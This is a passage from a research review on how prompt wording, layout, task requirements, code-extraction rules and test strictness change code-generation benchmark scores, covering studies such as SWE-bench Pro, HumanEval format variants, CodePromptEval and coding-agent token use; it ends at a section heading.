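The percentages describe what models added to the prompts, but models often added several things at once, so the percentages don't show which addition made the difference. A control group of prompts that the models rewrote without seeing the errors would have helped. Midolo and colleagues say they did not measure how effective the guidelines are. They surveyed 50 practitioners, and 88% considered it useful to specify the input and output format.

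### SWE-bench Pro without its requirements

The same question arises on a larger scale in whole repositories. Each SWE-bench Pro task has a problem statement, written in the style of a GitHub issue, and a list of requirements. Where needed, it also has an interface, which gives the names and signatures of functions that the tests call. Deng and Da removed the requirements and interfaces and left only the problem statement:

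| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

Both models lost around two thirds of their solved tasks. Deng and Da attribute the loss to narrow tests, which accept only some of the valid solutions. With less guidance, agents write more varied solutions, including valid ones that the tests reject.

This is plausible because the benchmark's creators based the requirements on the tests. If a test checks for a particular error message, for instance, a requirement gives its exact wording. In one task, the agent has to add Google Books as a source of book data for the website Open Library. The requirements name a function, `stage_from_google_books`, that the problem statement never mentions. An agent that sees only the problem statement could build the feature correctly under another name and fail any test that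 calls the function.

But the requirements also help the agent do the work. In the same task, they name the files to change and explain when the program should turn to Google Books, so an agent without them may write worse code. Deng and Da don't report how many of the failed solutions were valid, so we don't know how much of GPT-5's 17.5-point loss comes from each cause.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) treats working from an original issue and working from an edited specification as different conditions. Both are legitimate to measure. Working from the original issue includes figuring out what the user wants, while working from an edited specification mostly tests whether the agent can build what someone has already specified.

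### How often do tests reject valid solutions?

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, provide the best estimate so far. A task is overspecified if its tests require details that its description leaves open. To find such tasks, they gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models answered no. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

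The two models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In one flagged task, a date field in the web framework Django crashes when a user enters an enormous year. To resolve the issue as written, a fix only has to stop the crash, but the tests pass only if the program returns the text "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as Django already does for other invalid dates, would fail these tests.

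Tests can also cover more than the task description does. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example from the mathematics library SymPy. The task description mentions one missing solution to an equation, but the tests also check fixes for other problems.

Aggarwal and Hu then checked their flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks and regraded 2,186 patches (code changes) that had failed only the tests for the fix. Of these, 61% now passed. Some may still be wrong, because any weaker test lets more patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were valid, each of the 30 best submissions would gain 33 to 60 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu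 treat that as an upper limit.

On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, the two models flagged 35% of tasks, even though they could see the requirements and interfaces. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used a different method and estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken, with overly strict tests and underspecified prompts among the main reasons. It withdraws the company's earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The added requirements therefore do not cover everything the tests check.

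Prompts written from scratch can also leave out requirements. *TestJack* (2026) examined DeepSWE, a benchmark whose authors wrote and reviewed their own task descriptions. In 29 of its 113 tasks, the prompt omits at least one requirement that most models with passing solutions did not meet. These omissions did not lower scores because the official tests let those solutions pass, but they could have if the tests had checked for the missing requirements.

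## Does layout alone change the score, and how much of the change comes from the scoring?

A prompt can present the same task as a Python docstring, as text under headings or as a set of labelled fields without changing any requirement. The correct function is the same in each case, so any change in the score beyond chance must come from the code the model wrote or from how the harness scored it.

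### HumanEval in five versions

Thureck and colleagues converted all 164 HumanEval problems into JSON, YAML and Markdown. JSON and YAML store information in labelled fields, and Markdown marks headings, tables and code with simple symbols. In the original prompts, examples appear under various headings, one of which reads "for examble", and notes sometimes come before the examples and sometimes after. The converted versions use fixed labels in a fixed order but keep the wording, including its mistakes. For a fifth version, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, rewrote the docstrings to make them clearer.

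In July 2025, GPT-4o solved every problem ten times in each version, which makes 8,200 runs.

| Version | Mean pass rate | Problems solved in all ten runs | Problems failed in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 90.1% | 79.9% | 4.9% |
| Markdown | 89.0% | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Original | 88.6% | 75.0% | 3.7% |
| YAML | 87.3% | 73.2% | 5.5% |
| Rewritten docstrings | 74.8% | 63.4% | 18.3% |

None of the three converted versions differed significantly from the original. JSON's lead of 1.5 points is about 25 more successful runs out of 1,640. The version with rewritten docstrings did significantly worse (p = 0.002 compared with JSON). Thureck and colleagues used tests for independent groups, although all five versions contain the same problems. A paired test might have detected a smaller difference, so the experiment doesn't rule out a layout effect of a point or two.

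Layout did make the code more uniform. With the JSON prompts, GPT-4o gave practically identical code in all ten runs for 26 problems, compared with 14 for the original prompts. The average similarity between runs also rose significantly, from 0.787 to 0.842 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Changing the layout can therefore affect how a model writes a function without measurably affecting whether the function works.

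Thureck and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues, who found that GPT models gave significantly different results with plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML prompts. The effect was weaker in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and no format was best in every case.

### Did the rewritten docstrings keep their meaning?

Thureck and colleagues describe all five versions as semantically identical, but they checked only a sample of the rewritten docstrings. Their results suggest that some of the unchecked docstrings changed the task. The number of problems that GPT-4o failed in all ten runs rose from 6 to 30. The mean pass rate fell by 13.8 points, equivalent to about 23 problems, so these 24 additional problems could account for nearly all of the fall.

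Ten failures out of ten are more typical of a docstring that now describes a different function, or has lost a detail that the tests check, than of one that is only a little harder to read. Slightly harder wording would probably have made many problems pass somewhat less often. The typing errors that Akli and colleagues added to HumanEval did not change the requirements, and they lowered the score by only about one point on average. Thureck and colleagues suggest instead that the Mistral model adapted the prompts to its own training data and made them less suitable for GPT-4o. Comparing the 30 docstrings with the originals by hand would show which explanation is right.

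### Problems retold as stories

Jang, Han and Yoo (2026), in *StoryCoder*, changed the wording much more. In their method, a model picks a type of algorithm and a genre, such as fantasy adventure or mathematical mystery. It then retells the problem as a story that includes the constraints and the examples. They tested 11 models on 105 HumanEval problems, 175 from LiveCodeBench and 265 from the competition site Codeforces, and report an average relative gain of 18.7% in pass@10. The table shows the average pass@10 of the eight open models:

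| Prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 81.3% | 26.4% | 18.0% |
| Paraphrase | 83.8% | 27.2% | 19.3% |
| Story | 89.8% | 32.2% | 27.4% |

Ordinary paraphrasing made little difference. The stories scored much higher, but pass@10 favors varied answers, and the setup gave the story condition more variety. Its ten answers came from five different stories, each used once alone and once with the original problem attached, while the ten baseline answers all came from one prompt at a low temperature of 0.2. With about four attempts or fewer, the stories had no consistent advantage, so the study gives no reason to expect them to raise pass@1.

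Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model than most of the open models, wrote their stories and may have worked out part of the solution while doing so. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote the stories, the HumanEval average was 83.5%, no better than with paraphrases. Jang and colleagues also tested three newer models on LiveCodeBench, with five attempts per problem. When a story was added to the original problem, these models solved between one and four more of the 175 problems.

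### Names, keywords and examples

Small prompt edits strongly affected the scores of older code models. In *A Simple, Yet Effective Approach to Finding Biases in Code Generation*, Mouselinos, Malinowski and Michalewski (2023) replaced function names with "func", deleted keywords from the descriptions, or deleted the examples. Codex's pass@1 on HumanEval fell from 49.4% to 44.5% with the names replaced, to 41.4% with the examples deleted, and to 24.2% with the names replaced and the keywords deleted.

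They deleted a keyword only if their software found a similar word elsewhere in the prompt, so that a reader could still recover the meaning. This check is fairly loose. In one case, they cut "binary" and "two strings" from a description that asks for the "binary XOR" of "two strings", and the reader has to infer both from the function's inputs and an example. Some of the drop may therefore come from under-specified prompts. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the size of these effects is mainly of historical interest, but Zi and colleagues' results with bare signatures suggest that names still carry information.

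### The argument that scoring is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, using greedy decoding. They scored the answers with conventional automatic rules and then with a model judge, a language model that decides whether each answer matches the reference.

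The paper's most striking result comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the conventional method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005 and the average accuracy was 90%. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, but a range that wide across 12 templates would mean a standard deviation of at least 0.035. A range of 0.017 would fit.) Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

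The conventional method for scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options and counts the most probable one as its choice, without using any answer the model writes. Some templates label the options with letters, others use numbers, and some require a full sentence such as "I have chosen option B". If the scorer looks up the probability of a label that the template doesn't use, the score can be close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This may explain the worst template's score.

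It also means that one method scored probabilities and the other scored written answers, so the ARC-Challenge comparison doesn't show what happens when the same answers are scored in two ways. The results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, come closer to showing that. The conventional scorer for MATH extracts the final answer and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the reference. Model rankings were equally stable under this scorer and under the judge, with correlations of 0.96 for both. A good automatic scorer is apparently enough to remove the problem.

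Some sensitivity remained even with human graders. Hua and colleagues had people check one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. The model answered 27% of the questions correctly under some templates and wrongly under others, rising to 48% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The averages stayed stable because gains and losses mostly cancelled out. The repaired and broken solutions that Akli and colleagues counted on LiveCodeBench show the same pattern in code.

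### What carries over to code

None of the six benchmarks tests code generation. Unit tests do much of what the model judge did for written answers, because they accept any function that behaves correctly, whatever algorithm or variable names it uses. A code benchmark therefore avoids one large source of artificial sensitivity, unless its tests reject solutions that fit the task description.

Apart from truncated answers, the main remaining risk is code extraction, where rigid rules can still do damage.

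| Problem in the answer | What happens in the harness | Would a user have the same problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Code fences, the lines of three backticks that mark code in Markdown | The program fails with a syntax error | No, because a chat window hides them |
| A stray "python" or "java" before the code | Python stops at an undefined name, and Java does not compile | No, the user would delete the word |
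| Sentences before or after the code | The program fails with a syntax error | No |
| A fenced block inside another one | The extractor may stop at the wrong fence and cut off the code | Sometimes, because the display can break too |
| Several blocks of code | The harness may run a draft or a usage example | No |
| A different function name | The tests can't find the function | Only if other code uses the expected name |
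| A missing import line | The program stops with an error | Yes, unless the user's file already has the line |

The failures in the last two rows come partly from the model's output, but the harness also matters. About 14% of HumanEval prompts begin with import lines such as `from typing import List`. If a model returns only the function and the harness doesn't put these lines back, a correct function can fail.

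While comparing system prompts, Cheng and Mastropaolo found that stray language markers, such as "java" or "python" in front of the code, often stopped it from compiling or running and could have reduced pass@1 to zero. They removed the markers and other extra text before scoring. They don't report scores without this clean-up, so we can't tell how much it changed their comparison of prompts.

### Scores before and after extraction

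Extracting the code from a model's answer before scoring it can reverse a comparison between models. In an early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave two versions of GPT-4 the same 50 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode. They asked for code only and submitted each answer exactly as the model wrote it. The March 2023 version passed 52% of the problems and the June version passed 10%. The June version had started to put code fences around its answers. With the extra text removed, the March version still passed 52%, but the June version passed 70%, nine more problems than the March version.

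Code fences can also distort a comparison when only some of the models write them. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares a base model with two fine-tuned versions at repairing faulty programs. All three are diffusion models, which revise a whole text repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right. The fine-tuned versions had learned from their training data to write code fences, while none of the base model's 6,368 programs contained one. Without clean-up, one fine-tuned version passed about 12% to 13% of the time on the HumanEval+ tasks and the other 2% to 3%. On the other benchmarks, they averaged 59% and 70%, ahead of the base model's 53%. The first clean-up rule cut the text at any line that began with a fence, so it missed fences in the middle of a line.

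Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTransBenchmark*, provide the most thorough measurements. Eight open models translated programs between languages such as Java, Python and Rust. The prompt asked for a fenced code block and included a worked example. Kowalczuk and colleagues then scored the same answers with four extraction methods. The first removes only the fences, and the second also removes lines with familiar openings such as introductions. The strict method assumes that the answer starts directly with code and ends with a closing fence. The flexible method scores every line for signs of code, such as brackets and programming keywords, and for signs of prose, such as bullet points. It also repairs missing fences. The table shows five of the models:

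| Model | Fences removed | Fences and introductions removed | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 56.3% |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.4% | 26.0% | 25.3% | 27.5% |
| Mixtral | 15.6% | 21.5% | 5.4% | 23.1% |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 21.3% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 22.7% |
| Llama 3 | 11.3% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 17.9% |

When only the code fences were removed, Codestral, a model specialised in code, scored slightly below Dolphin-Mixtral. With flexible extraction it scored twice as high. Llama 3 scored zero under the strict method because its answers did not have the layout that method requires.

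The flexible scores are probably more accurate, because a bad extractor can easily make a correct program fail, but removing extra text will rarely make a wrong program pass every test.

The choice of extractor often changes the score more than the prompt does in the same study. Replacing a minimal prompt with the one that specified the format raised Dolphin-Mistral's score from 17.2% to 22.7% and plain Mistral's from 7.0% to 8.5%. For Dolphin-Mistral, this gain was larger than the difference between extractors. The task was translation and the models are fairly old, so newer models may follow format instructions better.

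### Choosing which code to run

Studies have no standard rule for extracting code from a model's answer. Thureck and colleagues removed code fences and, when GPT-4o gave several solutions, used the first. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) takes the longest block that is marked as Python and has valid syntax. If there is none, it tries other blocks and then the unmarked text, and it counts an answer without usable code as empty. If a model writes a short function with a bug and then a longer corrected version, Thureck and colleagues' rule selects the faulty function, while *NovelAPIBench*'s selects the corrected one. If a model writes a correct function followed by a long usage example, *NovelAPIBench*'s rule may select the example.

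Scoring needs another rule for models that keep writing after the function is finished. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (2024) describes a benchmark in which models fill gaps in existing code. Its harness removes lines from the end of the output until the remaining code is syntactically valid in the gap.

Nested fences are harder to handle. If a user asks for a Markdown tutorial with two Python examples, the model may put the whole tutorial in one fenced block and each example in its own block inside it. The fence that closes the first example can then end the tutorial's block early. *LatentMD* (2026) tests such cases with 4,179 prompts and cites reports of the same fault in tools from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The fault should be rare when the prompt asks for a single function, but it is more likely when the prompt asks for documentation or a full explanation.

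### Telling better code from better formatting

Prompt scaffolding often changes the form of the answer, which can affect whether the harness extracts the code correctly. An instruction to return only code can raise the score just by making the code easier to find, and a friendly persona can lower it by adding an introduction. If the harness misses the code more often under one prompt than under the other, the extraction errors appear as a difference between the prompts.

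One way to check is to save the complete answers and score each prompt's answers with several extraction methods. If the gap between two prompts disappears under a better extractor, it came from the scoring. If it remains and is larger than chance would explain, the programs themselves probably differ. This test would be useful for some odd results in other experiments, such as o3-mini's low score on the bare HumanEval+ problems.

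The experiments so far don't allow a general estimate of how much prompt sensitivity in code comes from scoring, because Kowalczuk and colleagues varied the extractor for only one prompt, and Thureck and colleagues varied the layout with only one extractor. With code fences removed, changing the layout moved GPT-4o's score by at most 1.5 points from the original. This fits Hua and colleagues' view that modern models are fairly robust to layout, but it covers only one model and one set of short problems.

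Ignoring formatting errors when scoring code is not always right. Chen, Zaharia and Zou regard GPT-4's added code fences as a real fault because the prompt asked for code only, even though the code itself had improved. The fences would hardly matter to a programmer reading the answer in a chat window, but they would break a program that runs the answer directly.

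## Which part of a longer prompt does the work?

If a developer adds a page of advice on careful programming to a prompt and the score rises by ten points, the advice may be the cause, but so may the added length, the headings or any instructions on how to format the answer. *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a study of web development, adds that a model may behave differently just because the prompt presents the task as one that needs a special module.

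Some long prompts also have the model write a draft, test it and try again. These extra attempts raise the chance of success even if the prompt's advice is useless.

An ablation, an experiment that removes or adds one component and measures the change, can tell these explanations apart only if the versions it compares differ in the right way.

### Headings only, and a placebo

İşcan ran an experiment of this kind with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the very small Qwen model. The system prompt under test was a "skill", a file of reusable instructions for a coding agent. It borrows from Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. The model must treat its program as a conjecture, design tests that would expose an error, and rate the severity of each test from 0 to 1. The full skill is almost 4,900 tokens long.

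İşcan compared the skill with the bare task and two controls. The headings-only control keeps the skill's headings but deletes the procedure beneath them. The placebo replaces Popper's ideas with general programming advice of similar length. İşcan registered the hypotheses in advance and scored every answer with the HumanEval+ unit tests. For Qwen, a problem counted as solved if at least one of eight answers passed.

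| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Qwen 0.5B, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None (bare task) | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Headings only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Full procedure | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | 96.9% | 54.3% |

With the full procedure, Qwen solved 43 problems it had failed with the bare task and failed 7 it had solved, a difference far larger than chance would explain. But the headings alone did just as well, and the placebo scored only 2.4 points lower than the full procedure. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on Popper's ideas, though they may still add a modest benefit, since the 95% interval for the full procedure's lead over the placebo runs from −4.3 to 9.2 points.

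For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the intervals for all six pairwise differences between prompts lie within five points of zero, the margin İşcan had set for equivalence. This rules out a large effect on HumanEval+, where the model already scored near the maximum, but prompts may still make a difference on harder tasks. A pilot test had put the full procedure 14 points ahead of the bare task, but it used only seven problems, so the lead came from a single problem. İşcan also ran Sonnet inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which may add its own instructions even to the bare task.

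### What the comparisons leave mixed

None of the comparisons changes just one thing.

| Comparison | What it mainly tests | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Headings only and bare task | Structure | Having any system prompt at all, and a rule about the form of the answer |
| Full procedure and headings only | The instructions under the headings | Length, and the amount of Popperian vocabulary |
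| Full procedure and placebo | Popper's method against ordinary advice | Layout, and length if the match is imperfect |

The placebo contains real programming advice, which could itself improve the score. Its similar score therefore suggests only that Popper's method is no better than ordinary advice, not that advice has no effect. İşcan has not yet published a table of token counts, but the prompts are public, so readers can check how closely their lengths match.

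İşcan credits the gain to structure, but the headings-only prompt also includes an "output contract", and the form of the answer seems to have mattered a great deal. On the bare task, with one greedy attempt, Qwen solved only 5.5% of the problems. Zi and colleagues measured 65.9% on the original HumanEval for the next larger model in the family, which has three times as many parameters. A smaller model under stricter tests should do worse, but hardly by that much.

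The best-of-eight score is also odd. If every problem had the same 5.5% chance of success on each attempt, eight attempts would solve 1 − 0.945⁸, or 36%, which is close to the 34.8% that Qwen reached. But benchmark problems normally differ widely in difficulty, so successes are concentrated on the easy ones, and eight attempts with the same average success rate solve far fewer problems. So either the failures on the bare task had little to do with difficulty, or the seven random attempts did much better than the greedy one. Under the full procedure, the random attempts did worse, at about 23% against 37.2%. A fault in the form of the answer, which random sampling sometimes avoids, would fit these numbers. Sorting the failed answers by type would test this, which İşcan lists as future work.

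A single sentence asking for a complete function in one code block might therefore have produced much of the gain, but the experiment did not test this. A result for the reasoning model o3-mini in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* gives the idea some support. The model's unusually low score on the bare task rose to about 88% on average when the prompt asked for the code inside JSON or XML.

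İşcan measured single attempts only for the bare task and the full procedure, so we don't know whether a user who asks once would also get 37.2% with the headings or the placebo. When Qwen rated its own eight attempts with the skill's criteria, the answer it chose passed 25.6% of the time, against 24.9% expected from a random choice. It chose the same position in the list 60% of the time, and always taking the greedy answer would have worked better.

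### A judge that gave points for labels

Developers often measure the benefit of a skill by asking another language model to grade the output. İşcan also did this, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade from 0 to 20. The average grade was 4.6 for the bare task, 9.1 with headings only and 14.4 with the full skill. On the unit tests, the full skill had raised Sonnet's score by 0.6 points.

İşcan then gave the judge an output that contained the labels of a severity analysis but no code or procedure. The judge gave this output 10 of the 20 points for substance, while genuine outputs from the corresponding prompt averaged 14.0. The judge was very consistent when it regraded the same output, so repeating the grading would not have exposed the problem.

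The graded outputs came from only three hand-written cases, so the exact size of this bias is uncertain. But a judge that gives half the points to an answer with no code provides poor evidence that a prompt improves code.

### Placebos in later experiments

İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, applied the same idea to retries. When a program fails a test, many tools show the model the error and ask it to try again. İşcan took 40 hard pairings of a task with a small model and allowed four attempts under each prompt. With information about the actual errors, the models passed the visible tests in 10 of the 40. With a placebo that kept the form of the retry prompt but removed the relevant content, they passed in 12. The sample is too small to show that the two prompts are equivalent. In the same project, a method for distributing attempts had seemed to add 6 points, but the gain disappeared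 when İşcan gave the baseline the same number of attempts.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used advice about office supplies, formatted as a skill, as a placebo. The pass rate was 68.3% without a skill, 67.5% with a data-science skill written by a language model, and 66.9% with the office-supply text. The interval for the difference between the two skills runs from −2.2 to 3.4 points, so the relevant content added little if anything. The office-supply text also didn't clearly lower the pass rate compared with using no skill.

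Content can matter a lot when it supplies something the model doesn't know. *SkillCenter* (2026) tested a large library of skills against irrelevant ones of the same length. Skills chosen by keyword search never beat the irrelevant ones, but providing the right skill was decisive on tasks that depended on conventions documented only in that skill. A generated skill about data science, by contrast, probably repeats advice the model has already learned.

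### Why removing one part at a time can mislead

A common ablation removes one part of the full prompt at a time and ranks the parts by how much the score falls. This ranking is reliable if each part contributes the same amount whatever else the prompt contains. If the effect of one part depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction, the ranking can be badly wrong.

Take a prompt that may include a function's signature and two examples of its inputs and outputs. These invented scores show two ways in which the parts could interact:

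| Case | Neither | Signature only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parts overlap | 48% | 56% | 54% | 57% |
| The parts need each other | 48% | 48% | 48% | 56% |

In the first case, removing the signature from the full prompt lowers the score by 3 points, and removing the examples lowers it by 1. Removing both lowers it by 9, because both show what the function takes as input and either can largely replace the other. An experimenter who removed only one part at a time might conclude that neither matters much. In the second case, removing either part lowers the score by the full 8 points, so each seems responsible for the whole gain, but adding either one alone to the bare task has no effect.

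A factorial design distinguishes these cases because it tests every combination. In the first case, the signature adds 8 points without the examples and 3 with them. Its main effect is the average of the two, 5.5 points. The difference between them, −5 points, measures the interaction.

*Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports an example of this kind in a prompt for checking a scanner's alerts. Removing one of the prompt's five elements improved false-alarm filtering from 47.6% to 52.4%, which made that element look harmful. Removing it together with two others lowered the result to 33.3%. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 21 cases, where the improvement would be a single case, so the example illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of an effect.

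Each part added to a factorial design doubles the number of prompts to test. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested only 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, chosen to keep each component's main effect separate from the interactions between pairs. This smaller design can't fully separate those interactions from one another.

### CodePromptEval

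The best-known factorial experiment on code prompts dates from 2024. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, took 221 Python tasks from *CoderEval* and wrote 32 prompts for each, one for every combination of five parts:

- two examples of the function's input and output;
- a persona, a developer who writes clean and maintainable code;
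- a request to think step by step;
- the function's signature;
- a list of the software packages available to the function.

The resulting set of 7,072 prompts is called CodePromptEval. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral 22B answered each prompt three times at temperature 0.2. Every prompt asked for a Python function in one code block, so the effect of requesting the right format could not be mistaken for the effect of another part of the prompt. The researchers also removed any examples already in the task descriptions. They corrected each function's name before testing it, so including a signature could not improve the results just by supplying the name.

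The signature and the examples had the clearest positive effects, although the examples made no significant difference for Mistral. The persona, the step-by-step request and the package list had no significant effect on correctness in any of the three models. GPT-4o scored highest with the signature and examples together, at 57.5%, and lowest with the step-by-step request alone, at 47.1%. Using all five parts gave a lower score than using only the signature and examples.

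Khojah and colleagues suggest that the signature and the examples both help because they show how other code will call the function and what it should return. Without a signature, the models more often guessed the wrong number of arguments. On this account, the signature and examples filled gaps in the task description, while the persona and the step-by-step request only told the model how to work. This also explains why examples helped here but hurt so much in Cheng and Mastropaolo's Java experiment, where they were solutions to other tasks rather than descriptions of the function the model had to write.

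Khojah and colleagues infer from the gap of about 10 points between the best and worst prompts that prompting makes a difference in only about one task in ten. That estimate is too low if some tasks pass only with the worst prompt, because those losses cancel out gains on other tasks. A factorial design also tests only one wording of each part. An early version of the package list said that the function "uses" the packages, and the models made mistakes with packages they didn't need. The researchers reduced these mistakes by saying instead that the function has access to the packages but does not necessarily use them. If they had kept the first wording, they might have concluded that package lists are harmful.

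The parts of the prompt that did not improve correctness still changed the code. Among the functions that passed their tests, 71% of those written with only the examples lacked a proper docstring, compared with 22% of those written with the persona, the step-by-step request and the package list. The two groups include partly different tasks, but Khojah and colleagues consider the gap too large for the difference in tasks to explain fully.

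### Later replications

Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, repeated part of this experiment with six models, all from 2024 or earlier. On the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o scored 42.3% with the task alone, down from 47.7% in the original study, and 43.6% with examples, down from 51.6%. The benefit of the examples shrank from 3.9 points to 1.3. Across the three prompts used in both studies, the scores were 6.5 points lower on average, even though the model name, prompts and tasks were the same. That drop is larger than the effect of the examples in either study, and nobody has explained it. Rudyk and colleagues added a limit of 1,024 tokens, but they excluded tasks with cut-off answers, so the limit probably explains little of the drop.

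They conclude that the effect of a prompting technique changes differently across model families as newer models are released. For instance, including examples in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 solve about eight more tasks out of 195, but helped its successor GPT-4o solve only about two more. But they report no significance tests, and many of their comparisons depend on a handful of tasks.

The study also shows that without a factorial design, it is hard to tell which part of a prompt helped. The most successful prompt for GPT-4o combined a step-by-step request with two correct explanations and two deliberately wrong ones. With it, the model solved about eight more tasks than when given the task alone. Rudyk and colleagues credit the contrast between right and wrong explanations, but they did not test the step-by-step request with only the correct explanations, so the correct ones may have produced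 the whole gain.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* returns to a full factorial design with somewhat newer models, crossing three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. It reports that combined constraints lower scores in the GPT-4o family more than their separate effects predict. The largest gap was for GPT-4o-mini with a JSON format, the senior developer persona and a moderately urgent request for accuracy. Adding the separate effects gives a predicted score of 85.4%, but the model scored 73.2%, an interaction of −12.2 points.

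The gains from JSON and urgency did not add up, but this combination still did about as well as the plain prompt, which had no constraints and scored 73.8%. Six of GPT-4o-mini's eight triple combinations beat the plain prompt, and none of GPT-4o's eight did worse.

The calculation is also very sensitive to the plain prompt's score, because each prediction is the sum of the three single-constraint scores minus twice the plain score. If chance or a formatting fault had made the plain score 4 points too low, all eight predictions would be 8 points too high. GPT-4o-mini's average interaction was −7.6 points, so an unusually weak baseline could account for all of it. The eight negative results are not independent, since they share that baseline. In the two GPT-4.1 models, the average interaction was slightly positive, at 1.3 and 1.7 points.

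## Do prompt instructions still matter when the model works as a coding agent?

When a model gives a single answer, an instruction can affect only the text of that answer. A coding agent takes many actions before it submits its code, so an instruction can also change which files it reads, how often it runs the tests and when it stops. For example, an agent told to be absolutely certain could run the tests ten more times and still submit the same code.

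The pass rate would not change in that case, but the bill would. A measure that covers both is the cost per solved task:

cost per solved task = average cost of a run / share of runs that succeed

An agent that costs $1 per run and solves half of its tasks costs $2 per solved task. If an instruction to hurry cuts the cost per run to $0.60 and the success rate to 25%, the cost per solved task rises to $2.40.

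### Eighteen versions of the instructions

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, by Weinberger and Hozez (2026) of the company PointFive, measures how instructions change an agent's work. They used 24 small tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go, with hidden tests, and wrote 18 versions of the instructions for each task. The baseline describes the bug, names the file to change, gives the acceptance criteria and the test command, and tells the agent to stop when the tests pass. Eight other versions keep the objective, criteria and test command word for word and add a sentence or two of advice. The rest remove information or add something unhelpful, such as a wrong guess about the cause.

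Six large open models and Claude Sonnet 5 produced 4,644 valid runs across two harnesses, Claude Code and the much leaner PI.DEV. The table shows how many reasoning tokens the open models used, relative to the baseline for the same task.

| Added instruction | Reasoning tokens (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 |
| Think very deeply and verify the reasoning at every step | 1.6 to 2.2 |
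| Be absolutely confident and re-verify the change repeatedly | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Work efficiently, make the smallest sufficient change and stop when the criteria pass | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| The same requirements, restated | About 1.0 |

Restating the task made the prompt longer but added almost no reasoning, so prompt length does not explain the other increases. The exact wording mattered somewhat. In a follow-up, several paraphrases of the request for multiple approaches all increased reasoning, by factors ranging from 3.0 to 6.7.

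The extra reasoning did not produce more working code. Agents given the longer instruction, which asked for several approaches, succeeded in 95.2% of 878 runs, compared with 96.5% of 821 baseline runs. When Weinberger and Hozez matched the runs by task, model and harness, the baseline did better in 26 groups and the longer instruction in 13. The exact test gives p = 0.053 and the mid-p version about 0.04, so the longer instruction may have slightly lowered the success rate.

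With a baseline success rate of 96.5%, no instruction could have added more than 3.5 points, and the experiment could detect only effects of about 2.8 points or more. Asking for several approaches seemed to raise success from 80.5% to 85.3% on the harder combinations of task and model, but those combinations counted as hard because their baseline runs had often failed, partly by bad luck. In fresh runs on combinations chosen this way, the baseline succeeded 57 times out of 58 and the longer instruction 77 times out of 78. The same kind of selection weakens the study's evidence of harm on easy combinations, where success fell from 98.8% to 96.4%, because choosing cases in which the baseline did well overstates its success rate. The tasks also included almost no choices between software designs, where comparing approaches seems most likely to help.

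The instructions led agents to do different kinds of extra work. A language model labelled 2,801 of the reasoning texts without knowing which instruction the agent had received. Agents asked for several approaches typically considered three or four and discarded all but one, without making more edits. Agents told to be certain mostly repeated checks, taking a median of 1.75 extra actions after the tests had passed. One agent ran a passing test suite six more times. Claude Sonnet 5 responded especially strongly to this instruction in Claude Code, where its output grew by a factor of 4.1, though the 95% interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6.

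### When stopping early goes wrong

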